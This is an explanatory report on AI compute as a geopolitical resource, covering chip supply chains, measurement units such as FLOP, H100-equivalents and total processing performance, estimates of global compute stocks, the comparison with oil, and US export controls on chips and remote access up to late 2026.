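# AI compute as a geopolitical resource, and the case for countries to define, measure and share it together

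## What is AI compute, and in what units is it counted?

AI compute is the specialised hardware that developers use to train and run AI systems. It includes chips built for the arithmetic of AI and the larger machines that companies assemble from them. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, a guide for policymakers from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise uses the term for the infrastructure that AI requires. People in the industry also use the word loosely for the work that the hardware performs, which causes a good deal of confusion over units.

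A few firms make this hardware, and a few own most of it. Governments restrict its export, subsidise it and bargain over access to it, but they have no agreed definition and no common count of who has how much. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, so Epoch AI estimates the figures from company accounts, analysts' reports, customs records and satellite images.

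### From a design to a data centre

The basic unit of AI compute is the AI accelerator, a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in late 2022, was the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024.

Designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The result is a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. Nvidia sends its files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, usually 300 mm across. To make the finest features, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

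Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators and have TSMC make them, mostly at plants in Taiwan. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, and its Ascend chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026.

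A chip's arithmetic circuits are of little use without memory that can supply them with data quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts the memory and the arithmetic circuits side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step known as advanced packaging.

The scarcest step in this chain has changed from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the shortage to packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and to memory after that. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Memory rose from about half of the component cost of leading American AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Wafers were less of a problem because the four largest American chip designers took only about 11% of the world's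 most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, and could get more by outbidding other customers, since much of the rest went into phones and PCs.

Buyers usually install accelerators in groups, such as eight H100s in a server or, with Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, 72 chips in a rack that sells for around $3 million. Nvidia's statements imply an average price of about $25,000 per chip for the H100's generation, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that an eight-chip server costs 38% more than its chips alone. Networking equipment connects servers into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on one task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 such systems, found that the leading ones had more than 100,000 chips.

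Besides accelerators, a data centre needs ordinary processors, storage, cooling, a power supply and a building. The whole facility draws roughly twice as much electricity as its accelerators alone. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 accelerators draw 70 megawatts, and the whole site draws about 140.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

Developers use these machines for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting the model's internal values over weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model each time a user makes a request, and continues for as long as the model has users. Mostly the same chips can do both.

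A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A training run has a total in FLOP, while a chip has a rating in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The most common step in AI arithmetic is a multiplication followed by an addition. *Notable AI models*, Our World in Data's public chart of Epoch AI's data, counts this step as two FLOP because chip makers count it that way in their ratings.

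Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second, for numbers stored in eight bits. Suppose that a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days, and that the chips achieve 40% of their peak on average. That percentage is the utilisation. It falls short of 100% because chips sit idle while data arrives, while other chips finish their share, or while engineers replace failed parts. The 40% is an assumption, chosen for illustration. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

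100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × (8.64 × 10^6 s) × 0.40 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The result is of the same order of magnitude as the largest real training runs. On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data put the highest estimate for any model at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The imaginary cluster would need about 137 days to match it.

Researchers often run this calculation themselves because developers have largely stopped publishing their totals. For undisclosed totals, Epoch AI makes an estimate from hardware and usage, or counts the operations that the model's structure and training data imply, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Any error in the assumed utilisation changes the hardware-based estimate by the same proportion. The example gives 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 8.5 × 10^26 at 50%.

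### Precision

A rating in FLOP/s means little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. More bits make a number more exact, but they take more circuitry to process and more time to move. Scientific simulations, such as weather models, often need 64 bits (FP64). AI models can use much less exact numbers, and over the past decade developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 (FP16), then to 8 (FP8) and sometimes 4.

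The H100's rated peak, in Nvidia's specification, changes with the format as follows:

| Format | Bits per number | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 67 |
| FP16 | 16 | about 990 |
| FP8 | 8 | 1,979 |

The same chip can do almost thirty times as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP64. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, as happens between 16 bits and 8. The speed rises by much more than this between 64 bits and 16, because Nvidia gives 64-bit arithmetic a small share of the chip. Nvidia's brochures also list FP16 and FP8 speeds twice as high as those in the table. These apply only when half of the values in a calculation are zero in a fixed pattern, so careful comparisons use the lower, "dense" figures.

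Adding up a country's compute from press releases can produce large errors if the figures are for different precisions. Huawei's Ascend 910B is usually rated at 320 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, though *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports versions rated from 280 to 400. Its 8-bit rating is double its 16-bit rating. The 910B is about a third as fast as an H100 at the same precision, but comparing its 8-bit figure with the H100's 16-bit figure makes it seem about two-thirds as fast.

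Training totals have the same weakness. The Our World in Data chart does not adjust for precision, so it counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. If the developer in the example had trained in 16 bits, the same cluster would have produced half the total over the same 100 days.

### The H100-equivalent

To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts each into a number of H100s. The method, set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is to divide a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, and to multiply the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's sales data imply these values for some common accelerators, with the figure for the newest Google chip coming from the method page:

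| Accelerator | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (reduced version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.3 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.8 |
| H100, H200, H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |

Chips vary so much in computing power that plain chip counts are nearly useless. In one quarter of 2026, Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The same number of H20s would equal 120,000 H100-equivalents.

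Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. The row with three Nvidia chips shows two of the problems. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one. That difference matters most in inference, because a chip has to read the model's values out of memory to produce each new piece of text. If the memory is slow or too small for the model, even fast arithmetic circuits must wait for data. The H800, Nvidia's earlier version for the Chinese market, also counts as one. Its links to other chips are slower, to satisfy the American export rules of 2022, and this is a handicap in a large training cluster.

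Third, chip ratings leave out software. Two chips with equal ratings can do quite different amounts of useful work if programmers have spent years tuning code for one and only months for the other.

A count in H100-equivalents leaves out memory and communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that includes both. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate recent growth in inference capacity, but they are still the only unit with a long published series covering most of the world's chips. The main alternative is total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. It multiplies operations per second by bit length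 and usually ranks chips in much the same way.

### How much there is, and who uses it

By the end of 2025, the largest chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because chips take time to ship and install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if this takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Stanford HAI gives a figure of 17.1 million. All of these figures are imprecise. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, and its count excludes smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

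Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports from Epoch AI's data that just over 60 very large sites accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million, but they only hint that the total had roughly doubled since December, because some of the sites were still under construction.

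*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, 29 October 2026) gives the latest estimate of growth. It estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

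Some sources still cite an older, higher growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. That rate describes the total stock of compute since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. The nine-month doubling time describes growth in the amount of compute the industry adds each quarter. If these additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will gradually slow towards the same rate.

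According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip owners are not always the users, however. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. It also estimates that OpenAI split its compute over the year about evenly between inference and research and development. Much of the research and development compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs.

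Renting can also change who uses compute without any chip moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The owner, xAI, is a competitor of Anthropic and had built the site to train its own models. Colossus 1 therefore counts as xAI's compute when capacity is counted by owner, but as Anthropic's when it is counted by user.

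## Is compute a strategic resource in the way oil is?

Anthropic's decision to rent a competitor's data centre is one sign of how scarce AI compute has become. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes another at Google. In 2024 the company paid $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later it cut the compute of one of his teams in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

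The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, thinks compute matters to states as well as companies. Its paper *Compute is a Strategic Resource* likens compute to twentieth-century oil and steel because compute is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful economically and militarily.

The evidence for these properties is uneven. It is strong for concentration, since Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. American export controls show that a government can restrict access to compute, if imperfectly. Rental prices are a better sign of scarcity than chip prices, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026. IAPS points out that Nvidia's flagship chip costs three times as much as its counterpart did five years earlier, after inflation. But the newer chip also does far more work,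 and Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

As evidence of compute's economic value, IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. It offers the least evidence for military value. Models trained with more compute score higher on tests of reasoning and mathematics, but inferring military strength from those scores requires a further argument, and critics have challenged that inference.

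Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could use compute to regulate AI, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. A large AI data centre is detectable because it can draw tens of megawatts and cover several football fields. Its chips are excludable because whoever holds them can stop others from using them, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their performance ratings.

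The other inputs to AI lack these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control the people who have it. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, another material that governments try to track. They also admit that a state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal what its owner runs there.

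### From a research term to national policy

Policymakers got the idea that compute is a strategic resource largely from a simple description of machine learning. In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan explained that AI systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. He called these three components the AI triad. At the time, people compared data rather than compute with oil. In his Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan complained that they treated compute as a boring commodity when it was a source of leverage between nations.

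Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, and the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China the following year. In late 2025, he said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that events had confirmed his early view that computing power was central to AI.

China reached a similar view at about the same time. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from a state think tank, calls computing power a new productive force and a new focus of global strategic competition. It estimates China's total in 2020 at 135 exaflop/s, where one exaflop/s is 10^18 operations per second. More than half of that was in ordinary servers, so the figure does not measure AI compute specifically. The white paper ranks provinces by their computing power and describes "eastern data, western compute", a state project to build a network of hubs that lets the crowded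 east use data centres in the west. Planners were treating computing power as national infrastructure, rather like an electricity grid, a year before the American chip controls of October 2022.

Many governments now have policies of this kind. Canada has a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, the African Union's declaration on AI includes compute infrastructure, and the US AI Action Plan calls for more data centres and chip factories, as the Atlantic Council notes. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said that the last century ran on oil and steel and that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it".

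Companies have encouraged governments to think of compute as a strategic resource like oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the language to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments that every country needs "sovereign AI". Nvidia is working with more than ten countries on such projects, and OpenAI began a similar programme in 2025, with sites in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The paper prints a map from Nvidia's 2024 investor presentation beside a wartime map by the oil company Esso, which called oil the "key to victory". Nvidia sells more chips if governments believe the comparison with oil, which is a good reason to check how far it holds.

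### The comparison with oil

An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, while a barrel of oil will do the same work in ten years as it does today. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and does more work per watt. An operator short of electricity may therefore do better to retire chips that still work and use their power for new ones.

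Estimates of how quickly AI chips lose their value differ. Hyperscalers write off their chips over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry has argued for two or three, and Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) puts the productive life closer to three years than to five. Some evidence from 2026 favours the longer figure. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an analysis by Azeem Azhar in which AI compute outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter, more than the $21 billion its owners recorded in depreciation. But a shortage is keeping the price of old chips high, and that shortage may not last. A reader who replied to the strategic-resource argument on Peter Wildeford's newsletter recalled the late 1990s, when companies laid far more optical fibre than was needed.

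Compute matters to a government as a share of the world total, and that share shrinks as other countries add chips, even if its own never wear out. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A country that held a tenth of it at the start of the year and bought no more chips would have finished with about 3%. An embargo on chips therefore works more slowly than one on oil. A country without oil imports burns through its reserves and then has to ground its aircraft, but a country without chip imports can keep using the chips it has and falls behind only as others add more.

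Compute also cannot be saved for later, which makes it more like electricity than oil in this respect. *The Compute Primer*, by the blogger williamdavid, points out that an idle hour of GPU time costs as much to finance as a busy one and earns nothing. If 100,000 H100s stand idle for 100 days, their owner loses enough computation for a very large training run and can make it up later only by taking time from other work. Governments can fill a strategic petroleum reserve in quiet years and draw on it in a crisis, but chips held in reserve would become obsolete. If the chips were kept running instead, a government could only redirect them from other work.

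Compute is also less uniform than oil. An hour on one company's chips may produce much more than an hour on another's, and two companies may pay very different prices for the same compute. Exchanges are trying to change this. In August 2026 the Chicago exchange CME announced futures on the hourly rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that these would give compute its first public reference price. A CME executive likened them to oil futures, according to the Beijing News article *全球首个算力期货即将登场，AI行业定价权或面临洗牌* (Zhang, 2026), and Shanghai's government has called for preparations for compute futures there. CME planned to start trading on 5 October, subject to approval. Later that month, EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that the US regulator's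 review of two GPU-rental futures would run until 9 November.

Distance matters much less for compute than for oil. An importer of oil needs tankers or pipelines, but a company can rent chips on another continent and use them within minutes. Rented compute is also easier to lose, because the owner of the chips can disconnect the customer at any time, while an oil seller has no control over the oil once a tanker has unloaded it. The data centre also remains a fixed target, wherever its users are. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, mention Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example of how one state might reduce another's compute.

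The most important difference is that compute is "not discovered, but made", as another of Wildeford's readers put it. The scarce resource is the ability to make advanced chips, along with the machines and materials this requires. Any country could in principle acquire that ability, but it has proved harder to spread than oil wells, and the production of advanced chips is more concentrated than oil production ever was, according to IAPS.

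A country that cannot make the chips can still host them. Cheap energy has less influence on where they go than oilfields have on where wells go, because electricity is a small part of the value of compute. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the European think tank ECFR, calculates that a megawatt-hour that cost about $95 wholesale in Europe in 2025 could bring in around $8,540 if it powered the newest AI chips and their owner rented them out at Amazon's list prices. Most of that revenue has to pay for the chips.

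Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) use a financial model in *The Compute Coalition* to estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking of countries, largely because projects there move fastest. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building a year faster would lift India from fifth to second. These results depend on the model's assumed timelines, but they suggest a difference from oil, because a country cannot change the size of its oil reserves by changing its planning rules.

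### What oil producers found out

Yew and colleagues instead use the oil comparison to argue that a country can own a resource and still depend on outsiders for it. They base this conclusion on a study of how foreign companies dealt with the oil states of the Middle East in the twentieth century.

Early on, foreign companies held concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to the oil under a territory. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP) used complicated formulas to calculate the government's royalties, which kept negotiations focused on technical details rather than on who should control the oil. From the 1970s, new contracts gave producing countries more formal authority. Many of these countries remained dependent even after nationalising their oil, because local staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed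 abroad.

Yew and colleagues see the same risk in projects for sovereign AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and much of such training covers its own products. A business needs a licence to put Nvidia's NeMo software into full use, and licences start at $4,500 per GPU per year. Yew and colleagues therefore recommend that governments measure how much technology a supplier transfers and distinguish training in one company's tools from skills that would work with any supplier's. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, already scores its suppliers on factors such as local training and research.

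Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to these countries to buy their oil, whereas AI companies come to sell. A government that is one of many customers for chips has less bargaining power than one with oil. The main leverage oil states had was that they could withhold their oil, and most buyers of compute have nothing comparable. The oil states' history is therefore much more useful as a warning about dependence than as a guide to escaping it.

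### Does more compute mean more capability, or more danger?

People who call compute a strategic resource assume that more of it gives a country better AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policymakers have taken this assumption too far. Researchers found that large language models improve predictably with scale, which made compute a practical bottleneck for the most advanced models. Officials then began treating compute as a measure of how dangerous an AI system is, mainly because it is easy to count and license. For example, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, although its stated concern was weapons and cyberattacks.

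Gupta and Reddie give two reasons why this fails. First, developers can train strong models on chips that export rules allow, as the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek did with Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1. Second, many military uses need very little compute. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training models to pick out the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. In a war of attrition, a cheap drone with a modest model like these may matter more than a far larger general-purpose model.

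This argument is convincing for targeting and drones, and Sastry and colleagues had already listed small specialised models among the limits of their own approach. The argument is less conclusive for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Gupta and Reddie propose tests of whether, for instance, a system on mid-range chips can discover software vulnerabilities by itself. Until someone runs these tests, how much compute such attacks need is an open question. Gupta and Reddie also say that they do not consider compute irrelevant.

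For general capability, the objection is that algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) supports this by estimating much faster algorithmic progress than earlier work did, though its estimate depends heavily on an uncertain figure for how fast capability rises with compute. The usual reply, which IAPS also makes, is that everyone can use a better algorithm. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost, but companies with more chips can use the same savings to train larger models.

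Some algorithmic improvements favour whoever has the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The compute savings from both grow with the size of the training run, so small developers gain less than large ones. This result rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

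*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the contributions of compute, shared algorithms and each company's own know-how. Between the best models of 2022–23 and those of 2024–25, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress was worth only about 7.5 to 11 times as much compute, depending on the method. Compute explains most of the performance of the leading models. At a fixed, modest level of performance, however, shared algorithms and know-how let developers use less compute and still get slightly better scores. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in the data, depending on whether they look at the best models or at models good enough for a particular purpose.

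Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI could catch up with the leading developers using a tenth of the compute. Those two together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. Smaller developers could invent better methods, but the leaders also have excellent researchers, and more compute for experiments. They could also copy the leaders' methods, as several companies did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the leaders can copy them too. The most promising route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that this may reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

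Distillation works less well when the new model is smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics test. A version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

The lag between countries gives a rough idea of how much the extra compute helps. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The gap looks smaller in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), which reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. But private investment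 doesn't measure how many chips a country has, and a small difference in scores can coexist with a lag of several months.

Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, came close to the frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks chosen by Moonshot, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But with 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at its release and nearly twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, so it is hardly an example of a small model catching up.

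Having a lot of compute does not guarantee success. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and was still trying to catch up with the leading developers. Outside estimates suggest Meta was using about half of its compute in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total between them, so a country's stock of chips may be a poor guide to the models its companies can build.

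These comparisons of models leave out the compute needed to run them. A country can download an open-weight model a few months behind the best, but it needs chips to run that model for millions of people or to put thousands of AI agents to work. If agents take over more skilled work, as IAPS expects, the number of agents a country can run may matter as much as how good each one is. Clancy and Naugle propose to measure national power in AI by both quantity and quality, with one figure for total computing power and others for the number of frontier models a country has in each generation.

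## How have governments used compute as leverage?

A government that controls the supply of chips can bargain with every country that needs them. The United States has used this power more than any other country. It even controls chips made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and all advanced chip factories depend on American tools or software.

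The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has changed the target of its export controls several times since 2022. It first restricted chips shipped to China, then planned a worldwide licensing system. It abandoned that plan, allowed China to buy some of the restricted chips, and in November 2026 turned to the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Chips shipped to China

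The US export controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, and its links carried 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400, kept the processing speed the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It similarly modified the H100 to make the H800.

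A year later the bureau dropped the condition about links, which brought the H800 under control. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), relied on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

The formula includes a factor of two because each step counts as two operations, as in chip makers' ratings. The exporter uses the dense speed and takes whichever format gives the highest result. For the H100, the 8-bit speed gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the 16-bit speed gives the same result. The 64-bit speed gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288, which is below the limit.

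The 2023 rule also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this limit, a designer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. The H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's, so it is better at inference than would be expected from its TPP. Both times, Nvidia offered China a new product just under the published limit.

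The bureau also extended the controls to more than 40 other countries and to Chinese companies' foreign branches. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates if its parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau confirmed this in May 2026 because later rule changes had left it unclear.

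### A licence system for the whole world

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies could have imported chips almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo would have received practically none.

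Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 49,900 H100s, half the size of the example cluster in the first section. Data centre companies could have obtained more by becoming approved users. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), "universal" approval was open only to companies from listed countries, and "national" approval was a separate category. American cloud companies could therefore have built data centres in a country whose own companies had used up the quota.

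The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of a closed AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Nvidia and several governments objected to the rule. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the favoured allies, so the rule would have divided the EU's single market. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. A country that could not get enough Nvidia chips therefore took a legal risk if it used Huawei's instead.

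Washington then negotiated with countries one at a time. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. G42 had already promised to phase out Chinese hardware so that it could keep working with American suppliers. In this case the offer of chips changed another country's behaviour, but it is harder to show that denying chips to China has done so.

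### Selling to China on conditions

The Trump administration also began to allow some chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. In April 2025 it required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed its decision in July, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25%.

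The bureau put this into a rule in January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence. They now decide case by case, under strict conditions, and a tariff applies to chips of the same performance, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Loveless' *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* gives the H200 and MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, which is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's TPP.

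The conditions, published in the Federal Register, put American customers first. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its total shipments to users in the United States. This limit becomes stricter as a product ages, because American buyers move on to newer chips and the US total stops growing. Chinese buyers must also screen the people who use the chips remotely.

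In June 2026 the US government extended its demands from chips to models by requiring a developer to seek licences before releasing its most advanced models to foreigners. This requirement resembled the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. But in November the bureau deleted that rule's export classification for weights, so a similar demand would now need a different legal basis.

### Computing power rented abroad

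Until November 2026, a company in Shanghai needed a licence to import an H100 but could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the US export bureau that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export. The bureau repeated this in 2014, well before anyone used the cloud to train large language models.

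On 16 November 2026, the bureau released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order requires it.

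The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the supply of chips to data centres rather than the rental of computing power. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers.

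"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For H100s, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The number is smaller for faster chips, as their peak dense ratings show:

| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
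| H100, H200 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| MI300X | about 20,900 | about 570 |
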